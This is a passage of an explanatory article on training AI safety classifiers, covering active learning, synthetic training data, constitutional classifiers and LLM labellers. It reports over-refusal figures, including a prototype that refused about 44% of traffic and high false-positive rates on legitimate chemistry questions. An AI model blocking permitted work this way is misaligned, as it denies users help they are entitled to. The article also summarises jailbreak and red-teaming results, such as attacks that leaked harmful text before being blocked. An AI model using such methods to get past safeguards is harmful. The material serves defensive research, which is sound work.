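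That result won't transfer directly to harmful traffic. CIFAR-10's classes are equally common, but the typical exchange at the example service is harmless, as it is in nearly every cluster. *Similarity Search for Efficient Active Learning and Search of Rare Concepts* (Coleman, Chou and colleagues, 2020) tested a related method that spreads labels evenly across the data, and found that it never beat random sampling for rare concepts. For a safety classifier, "typical examples first" probably has to mean clear violations first, which requires a way to find them.

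Cui and Lu (2026), in *Asymptotic Theory of Iterated Empirical Risk Minimization, with Applications to Active Learning*, found that the best cases to select also depend on how reliable the classifier guiding the selection is. Earlier theory often assumed that a good classifier was already available without using any of the labeling budget. Cui and Lu counted the labels used to train the first classifier as part of that budget. When the budget was small, selecting the cases on which the first classifier was most confident gave worse results than selecting uncertain ones, because the classifier was often wrong and its confident picks reinforced its errors. With a reliable outside classifier, selecting the confident cases worked better.

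The same analysis shows how to divide a budget between random labels and selected ones. The first classifier needs enough random labels to select useful examples, but each random label leaves less money for labeling those examples. The final error is therefore lowest at an intermediate split, and Cui and Lu found the same pattern when they trained classifiers to diagnose pneumonia from chest X-rays. Reusing the first batch of labels when training the final classifier also helps. Their theory covers simple linear classifiers and two equally common classes, so it can't give the right split for a base rate of 1 in 10,000.

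### Finding the first harmful examples

These methods require a classifier good enough to point towards harmful cases. A developer starting on a new category may have no such classifier and only a few known examples. The developer can have a language model write the first examples, as OpenAI did for self-harm, or search real traffic for items that resemble the known ones.

Similarity search relies on embeddings, lists of numbers that a model computes for each item so that similar items get similar numbers. The method of Coleman and colleagues starts with 5 positive and 95 negative examples. It looks up the nearest neighbours of each labelled example, typically 100 of them, and considers only those neighbours for labelling, so it never scans the whole collection. A simple classifier picks the next 100 items from these candidates, people label them, and their neighbours become candidates too.

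The researchers tested the method on images of hundreds of rare concepts, some as rare as 1 in 50,000. On ImageNet, a large public image collection, 2,000 labels were enough to find about 74% of the positive examples of an average concept, although those labels covered only 0.3% of the images. On the larger and messier OpenImages collection, the figure was about 35%. Scanning every image to choose which ones to label found almost exactly as many positives, so the method's advantage is that it needs less computation. On a collection of 10 billion images, it chose each batch in seconds on one machine, while the full scan took minutes on a cluster with tens of thousands of processor cores.

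The search works better when the examples lie close together. It found 68% of the monster trucks in OpenImages but under 9% of the images labelled "meal", which vary widely in appearance. Jailbreaks that users copy from one another share most of their wording, so they probably lie close together, as the monster trucks do. Fraud takes many forms, so examples of it may be spread out like the meals. If none of the first five examples is close to a particular kind of fraud, the search may never find that kind, and someone has to supply an example of it by hand.

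*Agile Modeling* (Stretcu, Vendrow and colleagues, 2023) describes a system built at Google that starts from a person's description of a visual concept instead of from examples. The person describes the concept in a few phrases, and the system retrieves the 100 images closest to each phrase. The person can also name similar things that don't count. For instance, someone who wants pictures of gourmet tuna might exclude canned tuna, and the system will then find images of canned tuna to use as difficult negative examples. The person rates 100 of the retrieved images, and the system trains a small classifier on the ratings. In further rounds, the person rates the images on which the classifier is least certain.

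Fourteen volunteers each built a classifier this way in under 30 minutes. For the more subtle concepts, classifiers trained on the volunteers' own ratings beat ones trained on crowdworkers' ratings, even when the crowdworkers had rated five times as many images. A written safety policy already contains the phrases needed for such a search, because it describes both what is forbidden and which borderline cases are allowed. *Zero-Shot Image Moderation in Google Ads with LLM-Assisted Textual Descriptions* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) uses written descriptions to find advertising images that violate Google's policies, without a large labelled training set.

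Grouping similar items can also save reviewers from judging the same thing repeatedly. In *Scaling Up LLM Reviews for Google Ads Content Moderation*, Google groups similar ads, has a language model review one ad from each group, and applies the verdict to the rest. The method cut reviews more than a thousandfold and found twice as many violations as an older model. However, one wrong verdict mislabels a whole group, so the method depends heavily on how well the embeddings separate ads that deserve different verdicts.

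### Google's study of confusing pairs

*Achieving 10,000x training data reduction with high-fidelity labels* (Krause and Chang, 2025) describes a method from Google's advertising business that aims to save labels by having experts review only the cases the current model can't classify reliably.

A language model first labels a large set of ads from a written description, for example of clickbait. The system then separately clusters the ads labelled clickbait and those labelled benign. Where a clickbait cluster overlaps a benign one, it looks for pairs of ads that are very similar but have opposite labels. At least one label in such a pair may well be wrong, and the pair shows where the model separates clickbait from benign ads. Experts label these pairs, with priority for those that represent more of the data. The model is trained further on some of the expert labels and tested on others.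 The cycle repeats until the model agrees with the experts as well as they agree with one another, or stops improving.

Krause and Chang measured agreement with kappa because even policy experts disagree about many ads and no set of correct answers exists. They tested two small Gemini models on an easier task and a harder one. For comparison, they trained the same models on about 100,000 labels from crowdworkers per task, about 95% of them benign. The expert training sets had about 400 examples for the easier task and 250 for the harder one, and about 40% were violations.

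| Model size and task | Kappa with crowd labels | Kappa with expert labels | Kappa between experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 billion parameters, easier | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.81 |
| 1.8 billion parameters, harder | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.78 |
| 3.25 billion parameters, easier | 0.36 | 0.56 | 0.81 |
| 3.25 billion parameters, harder | 0.23 | 0.38 | 0.78 |

The larger model improved by 55% to 65% with a few hundred labels instead of 100,000, while the smaller model performed about the same. Neither came close to the level of agreement between experts. These experiments used 250 to 400 times fewer labels. The 10,000-fold reduction in the title refers to larger production models, for which Krause and Chang give no comparable scores.

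It's also unclear how much of the gain came from choosing confusing pairs, because Krause and Chang changed the choice of examples and the quality of the labels at the same time. The experts' labels were much better than the crowdworkers', whose kappa with the experts was only 0.59 on the easier task and 0.41 on the harder one. A third model, trained on a few hundred random examples with expert labels, would have helped separate the two effects, although at a low base rate few of those examples would have been violations. The test examples were confusing pairs too, which may have favoured the models trained on similar pairs, and the scores don't measure how well either model handles ordinary ads.

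Krause and Chang found that labels needed a kappa above about 0.8 to beat crowdworkers' labels reliably. This is hard to achieve in safety work. Annotators reached 0.79 in *CourtGuard* and 0.55 on the difficult prompts that Ferrao and colleagues selected, and confusing pairs are also difficult by design.

Using fewer labels may not cost less, either. The easier task used about 650 examples for training and testing combined, each rated by two experts. If a weapons expert charged $58 per judgement, the estimate given earlier for a graduate-level science question, those ratings would cost about $75,000. At the example service's price, 100,000 labels from ordinary annotators would cost $50,000. The method saves the most when experts can judge quickly or when ordinary annotators can't do the work at all.

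### Where active learning fails

Finding more harmful examples doesn't always produce a better classifier. Coleman and colleagues also tested their method on 17.67 million sentences from Goodreads book reviews, of which 3.2% were spoilers. With 2,000 labels, classifiers trained on the selected sentences were no better than those trained on random ones. With more labels, up to 100,000, every selection strategy did worse than random sampling.

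With 50,000 labels, the better selection strategies still found about 17,000 spoilers, roughly ten times as many as a random sample would contain. The problem was that spoilers have little in common. Knowing that a sentence gives away one book's ending doesn't help to recognise a spoiler for another. In the embeddings, spoilers were spread almost evenly among the other sentences, while images of the same rare concept tended to be close together.

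The same may be true of some harms. A message that would be harassment from a stranger can be a joke between friends, and the wording alone may not show which it is. Counting the violations found would not reveal this problem, but a developer can check for it as OpenAI did, by training a second classifier on an equal number of randomly selected labeled examples and comparing the two on the same test set.

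The other failure, which is harder to notice, occurs when the classifier confidently scores a harmful exchange as safe. The exchange then enters neither the high-scoring stream nor the uncertain one. Retraining may not help, because most of the new labels come from kinds of harm that the classifier already partly detects, so it gets better at detecting those kinds and still misses the others.

The random stream is too small to make up for this. Of the almost 10 million exchanges that the example service's classifier does not flag each day, 100 are harmful, or about 1 in 100,000. Finding one by labelling unflagged exchanges at random would cost about $50,000. If the service labelled 2,000 exchanges per round and chose 700 of them at random, the random stream would contain a missed case about once every 140 rounds.

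Similarity search can find harmful cases that the classifier misses, because a developer can look up the examples most similar to a known miss, whatever score the classifier gave them. But somebody has to find that first miss, and a new attack family may have no known example to start from.

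## Generating training examples from written rules

A developer with no harmful examples to search from can write down what the policy forbids and have a language model generate examples from that description. Finding 500 harmful exchanges by random search would cost the example service $2.5 million, while a model can write 500 in an afternoon. It is less certain that a classifier trained on invented examples will catch real ones, and Anthropic and OpenAI got very different results when they trained classifiers this way.

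### Anthropic's pipeline

Sharma and colleagues trained Anthropic's first constitutional classifiers mainly on text that models had written. A constitution here is a written list of forbidden and permitted kinds of content. Turning one into a classifier takes eight steps:

1. Write the rules. The list for chemical weapons forbids help with acquiring or purifying restricted chemicals, for example, and permits explanations of school chemistry.
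2. Have a model write queries that cover the categories. Anthropic uses a "helpful-only" model, which has had no training to refuse.
3. Have the same model write harmful and harmless answers to the queries.
4. Use another model to find and remove accidental refusals.
5. Multiply the examples by translating them, rewording them, changing the operator's instructions and applying known jailbreak methods, alone or in combination.
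6. Add attacks from automated red teaming, in which a model reads descriptions of known jailbreaks and writes new ones.
7. Add a pool of ordinary benign text. Anthropic got this from outside contractors and did not use customers' conversations.
8. Fine-tune a language model on the result, so that it scores text for harm.

Attacks generated by automated red teaming need to be checked. The researchers kept an attack only if the resulting answer contained much of what the helpful-only model would say when asked the same question without the attack. They balanced these attacks with a similar number of harmless questions on the same dangerous subjects, such as whether international law bans chemical weapons. When included, the two groups together made up less than 2% of the training examples.

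For the last step, starting from a model trained only to predict text produced a better classifier than starting from one with safety training, probably because safety training had already instilled a different idea of harm. A safety-trained model may classify any discussion of explosives as harmful, while the chemical-weapons rules cover only a small part of that subject.

When the policy changes, the developer can edit the written rules and run the pipeline again without retraining annotators. But the developer still has to secure the resulting file of weapons advice, and has to find or make a helpful-only model if it doesn't already have one.

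### Where the labels come from

Each synthetic example gets its label from the request that produced it. If the developer asks for a query about purifying a restricted chemical, the result goes into the training set labeled as harmful, and nobody has to read it first. Translating or rewording the query should not change its meaning, so every variant keeps the same label.

A generated example is mislabeled whenever the model fails to write what the developer asked for. A model asked for a dangerous answer may refuse, go off topic or write something too vague to be dangerous. Suppose the developer requests 10,000 harmful answers and 5% are refusals. The training set then has 500 refusals labeled as harmful, and the classifier may learn to block refusals that the guarded model should give.

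A question generated as benign can also be so close to a forbidden category that its label is doubtful. Rewording a question can change its meaning, so the original label may no longer fit. And if the rules leave a boundary unclear, the generator will pick one interpretation, possibly applying it to thousands of examples. Human annotators would disagree about where the boundary lies, which would alert the developer to the problem.

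Sharma and colleagues ran into several of these problems. Many attacks from their automated red teaming failed to elicit an answer to the original question, and training on them made the classifiers worse. Some supposedly benign queries in the same data were too similar to forbidden ones. They therefore used none of this data to train the classifiers behind their best-known result, although it had improved the earlier prototype.

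### Learning from one label per answer

Because the pipeline supplies only one label per answer, Sharma and colleagues train the output classifier to predict that label after every token (a word or part of a word). If *s*ₜ is the classifier's raw score after token *t*, the prediction they train is

*p*ₜ = (1 − ω) · *s*ₜ + ω · max(*s*₁, …, *s*ₜ),

where ω starts at 0 and rises to 1 during training. By the end, the prediction is the highest score so far. That matches how the classifier works in use, since one high score stops the answer and nothing later can undo it. Training on the maximum from the start can be unstable, because only the highest-scoring token then teaches the classifier anything.

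This still penalises the classifier for scoring the harmless opening of a harmful answer as harmless. Imagine two answers that begin with the same safe paragraph, after which only one turns dangerous. Their labels differ, so ordinary training pushes the score for the shared paragraph towards 0.5. Cunningham and colleagues, who built the successor system, reduce the problem by weighting each position by

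*w*ₜ = exp(*z*ₜ/τ) / Σₖ exp(*z*ₖ/τ),

where *z*ₜ is the score before its conversion to a probability, averaged over 16 tokens, and τ controls how sharply the weights differ. They set τ to 1. A passage with a score of −3 then counts about 1/148 as much as one with a score of 2, so the classifier can call the opening harmless at almost no cost. A confident alarm in a harmless answer, on the other hand, gets a large weight and a large penalty. In their tests, averaging and weighting each lowered the success rate of attacks, and the two together worked best. Better training thus recovered some of the detail that a coarse label leaves out, without anyone marking where each answer went wrong.

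### The automated tests

For the main test, Sharma and colleagues trained classifiers on the chemical-weapons rules and used them to guard Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They assembled jailbreak attempts around ten forbidden questions and discarded attempts that failed to get a harmful answer even from a helpful-only model. From the rest, they held out 5,681 attempts that used methods absent from the training data. These succeeded 86% of the time against the model alone and less than 5% of the time with the classifiers.

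The classifiers appeared to add few refusals. On 5,000 random conversations from Claude.ai, the company's chatbot, they raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations. Given sampling error alone, the true increase could be from about 0.2 to 0.6 points.

Prompting a larger model to do the classification worked less well than training classifiers on the generated examples. The prompted classifiers stopped fewer attacks, refused more ordinary traffic and cost more to run, even when the prompt included 32 examples from the training set. The trained classifiers evidently learned more from the generated examples than a description of the task could convey.

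The held-out attacks were not entirely novel, however. An unfamiliar method changes the wording of the question, but the answer may still look much like those in the training data. The output classifier did better on the held-out attacks than on familiar ones. Sharma and colleagues suggest that the new attacks also tended to produce clumsy answers that were easier to spot. They also chose the thresholds using their jailbreak dataset, which may have slightly inflated the result.

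The test also scored complete answers, while a user sees the text as it is generated. In a separate check on 10,000 attempts, the researchers cut each blocked answer at the point where the output classifier would have stopped it. In 117 cases, the user would already have seen harmful information.

Most false alarms came from legitimate questions about chemistry. The classifiers blocked an additional 3.4% of chemistry-related queries from WildChat, nine times the increase on general traffic. The false-positive rate was 1.5% on chemistry questions from MMLU, a general knowledge test, and 26% on the graduate-level questions in GPQA. Larger classifiers did better on these questions, so some of the errors may come from limited understanding of chemistry rather than bad labels.

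### More examples and better contrasts

Adding training data substantially increased the share of attacks that the classifiers caught at a fixed false-positive rate. Adding more kinds of rewording and translation generally helped too, although the researchers tested this using only a quarter of the usual amount of training text. Larger classifiers also caught more attacks. A developer who has already written the rules can therefore improve a classifier somewhat just by using more computing power. Because the added data all came from the same pipeline, the result is weaker evidence of how well more examples would prepare a classifier for attacks from other sources.

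Sharma and colleagues trained one version of the classifier without the synthetic examples of permitted content, keeping only the general pool of benign text. Restoring those examples improved robustness by more than 40%.

Training on harmless examples helps a classifier catch attacks because it lets the developer set a lower threshold for blocking. Suppose a classifier that has not been trained on permitted chemistry gives an ordinary homework question a score of 0.7. The developer has to set the threshold above 0.7 to let the question through, so an attack that scores 0.6 also gets through. If training lowers the homework question's score to 0.2, the developer can set the threshold below 0.6 and catch the attack.

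The permitted list covered harmless chemistry, harmless questions on other subjects, and harmful requests unrelated to chemistry, such as phishing. The last group counted as permitted only because this classifier should leave it to others. Removing any of the three groups made performance worse, especially for the output classifier. The researchers could also reduce false positives by finding the subjects that one version refused too often, adding them to the permitted list and training again. People still have to make judgements for this, but about whole categories instead of single examples.

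### From 44% refusals to 0.05%

Red-teamers spent thousands of hours attacking an earlier prototype, not the classifiers used in the automated tests. Because its designers put robustness first, the prototype refused about 44% of Claude.ai traffic, too much for a public product. Its resistance to skilled attackers isn't enough to show that the later version, which raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, is equally resistant.

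The closest comparison is a classifier that the researchers built with the improved method and the prototype's rules, which covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Its false-positive rate on Claude.ai traffic was about 1.74%, and on a sample of the red-teamers' prompts it let through fewer attacks than the prototype, which had allowed 0.5%. But the red-teamers had designed those prompts against the prototype and had no chance to adapt to the new version. The researchers had also expanded the permitted list, changed the thresholds and added training data together, so the drop in false positives from 44% can't be attributed to any one of these changes.

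In January 2026, Cunningham and colleagues reported a refusal rate of 0.05% for the successor. They ran it for a month on live traffic in shadow mode, where the system records its decisions without acting on them.

| System | Subject | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|
| Prototype that red-teamers attacked | All four weapon types | About 44% |
| Improved method with the same rules | All four weapon types | About 1.74% |
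| Version in the automated tests | Chemical weapons | 0.38 points more than without classifiers |
| Later implementation of the 2025 design | All four weapon types | 0.073% |
| Successor with one exchange classifier | All four weapon types | 0.038% |
| Successor with two stages | All four weapon types | 0.036% |
| Final successor | All four weapon types | 0.05% |

The paper compares 0.05% with the earlier 0.38%, but 0.073% is the fairer baseline because it comes from the team's own implementation of the older design. Even that comparison involves different periods and guarded models. The final system refused slightly more than the two intermediate ones, and its main advantage was lower cost. At the example service, a flag rate of 0.05% would mean 5,000 flagged exchanges a day. At most 1,000 of these could be harmful, so at least four in five would be false alarms.

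### How much data the successor needed

The successor's first stage is a linear probe, a very small classifier that takes a weighted sum of the guarded model's internal activations. Cunningham and colleagues found that about a quarter of the synthetic dataset was enough to train it and that more examples didn't help. This is consistent with the earlier scaling results, which concerned full language models. A probe has far fewer weights to learn, and most of the interpretation of the text has already happened inside the guarded model.

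To try better labels, the researchers also had a larger classifier give each exchange a soft label, a score between 0 and 1 instead of a yes or no. Probes trained on soft labels performed about as well as those trained on the pipeline's original labels. This suggests that random labelling mistakes weren't holding the probe back. Systematic mistakes could still be, because the larger classifier presumably learned from the same kind of data and would repeat them.

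The best probe let through about 1.4% of attacks in a test on roughly 7,000 exchanges written by human red-teamers, with the threshold set to refuse 0.1% of WildChat. This is stronger evidence than a test on generated attacks. The researchers used only exchanges from red-teamers whose work was not in the training data. This implies that other red-teamers' work was, so the training set may no longer have been purely synthetic.

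Two of the successor's improvements required no new examples. One combined the probe with a separate language-model classifier, which worked better than either alone because the two made different mistakes despite learning from similar data. The other applied the team's existing input classifier to the answer as well as the question, so that it served as the exchange classifier.

### OpenAI's mixed results

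Markov and colleagues used text generated by an older model, GPT-3, more than two years before Anthropic's first results. To get the first examples for a category such as self-harm, they filled a prompt template with random details, including the narrator and the type of text, and people labelled the output. For rare categories, they showed the model existing violations and asked for more. People labelled these too, and performance improved noticeably.

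A third set was meant to correct a bias in early versions of the classifier, which scored the phrase "black women" by itself as hateful because the training data mentioned some groups mostly in hateful sentences. The researchers wrote templates that attach an insult to a subject, then filled in either a demographic group, which makes the sentence hateful, or an object such as a black blanket, which does not. Adding 69,000 curated examples raised average precision for hateful content (the area under the precision-recall curve) from 0.417 to 0.551.

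Adding generated examples to the training data without checking their labels made the classifier worse. The team generated a set twice the size of its labelled data and labelled each example according to its prompt, so text from a request for hateful content counted as hateful whatever it contained.

The effect of the 69,000 curated examples varied widely between categories. The table compares it with two other additions, with all scores measured on real traffic:

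| Category | Public data only | Plus 100,000 unlabelled real samples | Plus 69,000 synthetic examples | Plus synthetic and 60,000 labelled real samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 0.698 | 0.730 | 0.726 | 0.943 |
| Sexual content involving minors | 0.592 | 0.759 | 0.779 | 0.911 |
| Hateful content | 0.417 | 0.491 | 0.551 | 0.843 |
| Hateful threats | 0.393 | 0.643 | 0.570 | 0.851 |
| Violence | 0.490 | 0.529 | 0.532 | 0.640 |
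| Extremely graphic violence | 0.165 | 0.453 | 0.093 | 0.443 |
| Harassment | 0.258 | 0.369 | 0.326 | 0.453 |
| Self-harm | 0.063 | 0.281 | 0.086 | 0.621 |

The training method used the unlabelled samples to push the classifier to represent public text and real traffic similarly, so that it couldn't rely on features found only in the public data. This required no new labels and helped more than the synthetic examples in five of the eight categories, so a large part of the problem was that the training text didn't resemble the traffic. Labelled real samples helped more than either the unlabelled samples or the synthetic examples in every category except graphic violence.

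These scores are rough because a random test set of about 5,500 samples would contain only about nine hateful examples. The fall for graphic violence and even the rise for hate could be partly due to chance.

### Why the two companies' results differ

Markov and colleagues suspect that their noisy data did harm because they already had a large, carefully labelled set. Most earlier studies in which synthetic data helped had started with only a handful of labels. A shortage of labels would also explain Anthropic's success, since few labelled questions about chemical weapons existed. Synthetic examples barely improved the self-harm scores, even though the classifier had very few labelled examples of self-harm. This may be because most of the 69,000 synthetic examples had nothing to do with self-harm, as the templates that the paper describes concern insults.

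Checking the labels probably mattered more. The synthetic data that helped OpenAI was labeled by people or by templates that fixed the answer in advance, and the data that hurt had neither kind of label. Anthropic also takes labels from its prompts, but it filters out failures, and the attacks it filtered poorly did damage. The same pattern at both companies is fairly good evidence that unchecked labels caused the harm.

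The successful experiments also used contrasting examples. OpenAI's templates paired an insult to a group with the same insult to an object, and Anthropic's rules produced examples of both permitted and forbidden chemistry. In both cases, subject or tone alone no longer distinguished harmful examples from harmless ones, so the classifier had to learn what made an example harmful.

Part of the gap may also come from differences in testing. OpenAI used real traffic to test the effect of its 69,000 curated examples. Anthropic measured refusals on real traffic, but its automated tests used attacks that were similar to its training data. This difference is unlikely to explain the whole gap, given the successor's results on human-written attacks. The models that wrote the examples also improved greatly between GPT-3 and Claude 3.5, and neither company's experiments isolate the effect of this improvement.

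### Checking the label by debate

Several teams in 2026 added steps to catch bad synthetic examples before training. *BARRED* (Mazza and Levi, 2026) describes a method from the company Plurai for enforcing a business's own rules, such as never revealing where an employee is. The method needs a description of the rule and a few unlabelled examples.

A model first lists ways cases can vary. The system picks one variation and a label at random, and the model writes a borderline case to match, with a reason for the label. Another model, the advocate, defends that label before two judges and never changes its position. If both judges agree with the label within two rounds, the example enters the training set. If they don't, the first model rewrites the example in response to their objections, and the system discards it after too many failures.

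Mazza and Levi compared this with training on raw generated examples and with having a single model criticise and revise its own work:

| Check on the training examples | Accuracy on human-made tests | Accuracy on synthetic tests |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | 85% | 99% |
| None | 58% | 65% |
| Self-criticism | 53% | 65% |

Guessing would score 50% on a balanced test, so the classifier learned very little from the unchecked examples. The debate-trained classifier looked almost perfect on the synthetic test but had a 15% error rate on human-made cases. A developer who tests only on generated examples could badly overestimate a classifier's accuracy.

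The comparison doesn't show that debate itself is necessary. The version with no check also lacked the rewriting step, and a single independent judge might have caught most of the same errors. In one task, the judges accepted the intended label without any argument in up to 70% of cases. Debate also carries a risk, because the advocate always argues for the intended label and may persuade a judge who was right to object.

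### Checking realism

Other bad examples have the right label but don't sound like anything a user would write. In *Fence*, Lakara, Shi and Silavong (2026) describe a method they developed at JPMorgan to make generated queries more realistic. A generator writes harmful queries modelled on real harmless ones. A discriminator then sees one real and one generated query, guesses which is which and gives its reasons. Another model uses those reasons to rewrite the generator's prompt, and the cycle repeats until the prompt stops improving.

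The discriminator never judges whether a query breaks the rule. When the researchers let its prompt evolve too, it shifted toward detecting harmful content. This made it easy to tell generated queries from real ones, because every generated query was harmful and every real one was harmless, so the researchers had to keep its prompt fixed.

A classifier trained on this data could take the same shortcut and learn to recognise machine-written text. Making the generated queries more realistic makes that shortcut less useful, which may be why the method helped. On real queries labelled by people, the method raised macro F1 (the average of the F1 scores for safe and unsafe queries) from 0.86 to 0.92 for detecting prompt injection and from 0.45 to 0.66 for detecting off-topic questions.

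The second result is weaker than it looks. The test had 154 safe queries and 46 unsafe ones, so a classifier that never flagged anything would have an accuracy of 77% and a macro F1 of about 0.44. The classifier trained on single-pass data was hardly better. The full method's classifier caught some off-topic questions, but its accuracy was only 76%.

### Pairs of look-alikes

*SingGuard-NSFA* (2026), by the SingGuard Team at the Chinese company Ant Group, uses contrasting examples on a large scale. Its rules cover 185 kinds of threat to AI agents, such as attempts to steal data or misuse tools. For each kind, 74 openly available models write pairs of superficially similar examples, one risky and one benign. Using many models should keep the classifier from learning patterns specific to one model.

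A separate model labels every example without relying on the intended label, and the pipeline drops any example where the two labels differ. It removes near-duplicates within the risky and benign groups but never across them, because that would break up the most useful pairs. After translation into 132 other languages and a final check by a larger model, about 935,000 queries and 274,000 responses remained.

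The team trains a small classifier for each broad type of risk, using the look-alikes, examples of other risks, and ordinary benign text as negative examples. The team independently arrived at almost the same division as in Anthropic's permitted list, but for a different set of threats.

All four SingGuard models scored an F1 of at least 94% on tests that the team generated with a similar pipeline. The largest scored 91.3% on a test based on attacks from five public datasets. The drop is small, but two thirds of the examples in the second test were risky, so even flagging everything would have scored about 81%.

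Checks based on agreement discard the examples on which models disagree, which include the hardest ones, so the remaining training set is cleaner but easier. Mazza and Levi partly avoid this problem by rewriting rejected cases. Their method seeks out borderline examples, whereas Sharma and colleagues advise keeping benign examples away from the boundary. Both approaches can be right if a borderline example helps training when labeled correctly but harms it when mislabeled. Avoiding the boundary then makes sense for a developer who can't check each borderline example.

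### What generated examples leave out

None of these checks can find a kind of harm that the generator never produced. The most direct evidence comes from images. In *Limitations of Synthetic Data Generation in Specialized Data-Scarce Domains*, Zhang, Hussing and colleagues (2026) tried to train classifiers to recognise injuries for a rescue robot. They had 362 photographs of simulated wounds, and four hours of work with actors or dummies usually yielded only 8 to 16 more. Image generators could produce at least 2,000 pictures per class in under two days of computing.

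The researchers used several methods to expand each class to 2,000 training images, then tested the classifiers on real photographs. Adding images from some generators worked better than using the original photographs alone, but across five tasks no generator consistently beat AugMix, which distorts existing images and needs little compute and no generative model. Some generators copied the training images or produced anatomically impossible ones. More troublingly, others produced convincing pictures of textbook cases, with clean wounds, good light and a clear view, which were easier to classify than real photographs.

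The results may differ for text, because large language models are trained on far more material about fraud or chemistry than image generators are on simulated disaster scenes, and the test set here was small. Still, a text generator could fail in the same way. A model prompted to write a threat may produce an obvious one, while a real threat can depend on a private detail or a joke that is no longer funny. Anthropic's rewording and translation of its examples are roughly comparable to AugMix, so it would be useful to test how much of the benefit comes from those cheaper steps.

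Developers can deliberately widen the range of cases they generate. Mazza and Levi found that accuracy rose as they gave the generator more ways to vary its cases, though each addition helped less than the last. But a model proposed those variations from the rule and a few examples, so they reflect the cases it was already likely to produce. Lakara and colleagues acknowledge that their generated data may miss the variety of real inputs, particularly in new situations. Cunningham and colleagues say that data closer to production traffic would probably improve Anthropic's classifiers further.

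## Using language models as labellers

Language models can write training examples, and they can also label existing text, including real traffic. Developers use them as labellers in three ways. A model can read the policy and judge each exchange live. A large model can label a dataset that the developer then uses to train a small, cheap classifier. Or a model can label everything and send the doubtful cases to people.

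### Classifying from a written policy

In October 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, two models that anyone can download. The developer supplies a policy and a piece of content, and the model writes out its reasoning and a verdict. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) contrasts this with an ordinary classifier, which is not given the policy and has to infer it from thousands of labelled examples. A developer using gpt-oss-safeguard can change the policy by editing its text, without the new labels and retraining that an ordinary classifier would need. OpenAI's *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026) announced a set of teen-safety policies written as prompts for these models.

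The method still used human labels. OpenAI first built an internal version, Safety Reasoner, and trained it by rewarding verdicts that matched human experts' correct judgements. The model learned from those labels how to apply policies in general, so a developer with a new policy can start without any labels for it.

OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports results on three tests. In the hardest test, the model received several policies at once, and its answer counted as correct only if it matched the reference label for every policy.

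| Model | Several policies at once (accuracy) | OpenAI's 2022 moderation data (F1) | ToxicChat, real chatbot prompts (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.3% | 82.9% | 79.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 43.6% | 82.9% | 79.9% |
| Safety Reasoner | 52.2% | 82.8% | 81.3% |
| GPT-5 with reasoning | 43.2% | 79.8% | 81.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b, the larger model's starting point | 32.5% | 80.4% | 76.7% |

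An accuracy of 46% in matching all ten policies can be consistent with high accuracy on each one. A model that was right 93% of the time on each policy, with independent errors, would match all ten less than half the time. The extra training added 14 points on this test but fewer than three on either public dataset.

OpenAI says that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still do better than a model that reasons from a written policy. At the example service's price, 50,000 labels would cost $25,000, which a large company can easily afford for a common and stable category. Reasoning from the policy makes more sense when a risk is new or when only expensive specialists can label it. OpenAI also says that this reasoning takes too much time and computing to run on everything, so in areas such as biology the company runs Safety Reasoner only on content that a fast classifier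 has picked out. Even so, safety reasoning has taken up to 16% of all computing in some launches.

### Policies with many rules and exceptions

Real policies have exceptions, and models handle these much less well. *SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) tests this with 1,000 conversations, each paired with three policies of increasing difficulty. The easiest policies have about 16 independent rules. The next level adds exceptions and conditions, bringing the total to about 29 rules. The hardest level rewrites everything in terms of an invented framework, so a model can't rely on what it already knows about safety. The model has to name exactly the rules that the conversation breaks.

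| Model and method | Independent rules | With exceptions | Invented framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, whole policy at once | 54.0% | 35.3% | 12.9% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, whole policy at once | 38.6% | 2.0% | 0.2% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, one rule at a time | 46.5% | 42.3% | 8.0% |

gpt-oss-safeguard did poorly on policies with exceptions until it was asked about one rule at a time, with the relevant context already organised. This method takes about 29 calls per conversation instead of one. Anyone who has trained annotators would recognise the errors. Models matched keywords without checking who was speaking, so GPT-5.5 could treat a claim as endorsed by the chatbot when the chatbot had only quoted or denied it. They also applied exceptions because of a single suggestive phrase. A safety classifier usually needs only a yes-or-no label, which is easier to produce than a list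 of every broken rule, and few companies write policies as strange as the invented ones.

A classifier with fixed categories can't follow a new policy. In tests on user-defined policies, *AdaGuard* (2026) found that one such model, Qwen3Guard-8B, had a recall of 26.2% on one dataset and 2.25% on another. GPT-5.2, which read the policies, had 93.8% and 74.9%. But about three in ten of GPT-5.2's flags on the first dataset were wrong, even though harmful cases were common there.

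### Training a small classifier on a large model's labels

In the second arrangement, called distillation, the large model labels the training data once, and the small classifier then does the daily classification. Training sets for guard models (classifiers sold or released for this purpose) have become very large. *TRACE* (2026) lists 1.19 million examples for Qwen3Guard and 2.8 million for another Chinese model, YuFeng-XGuard. Having people label the smaller set would cost about $595,000 at $0.50 per example.

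Ovalle, Proud and colleagues (2026) make the best case for distillation in *Iris Content Guard*. Their company, Reflection, trained a classifier on 60,361 records labelled by a jury of language models and 106,978 with soft labels from a larger "teacher" model. The teacher was trained on an earlier batch of labelled records. The jury matched the majority vote of three human annotators on 88% of requests and 83% of responses.

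Many of the jury's labels were incomplete. A record labelled only as fraud may also belong under illegal activities, and treating every blank as a "no" would teach the classifier that the two never overlap. The researchers therefore marked each harmful record as negative in at most one unrelated category and ignored the other blanks during training.

They compared the result with other open models by setting each model's threshold so that it flagged at most 5% or 10% of safe items:

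| Model | Harmful requests caught, 5% limit | Harmful responses caught, 5% limit | Harmful responses caught, 10% limit | Computing per item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iris Content Guard | 78.6% | 93.2% | 97.5% | 1 |
| Shieldstral-1.0-3B | 40.4% | 65.7% | 76.3% | 2.0 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 62.3% | 31.0% | 63.7% | 3.2 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 66.1% | 39.5% | 76.2% | 14.2 |

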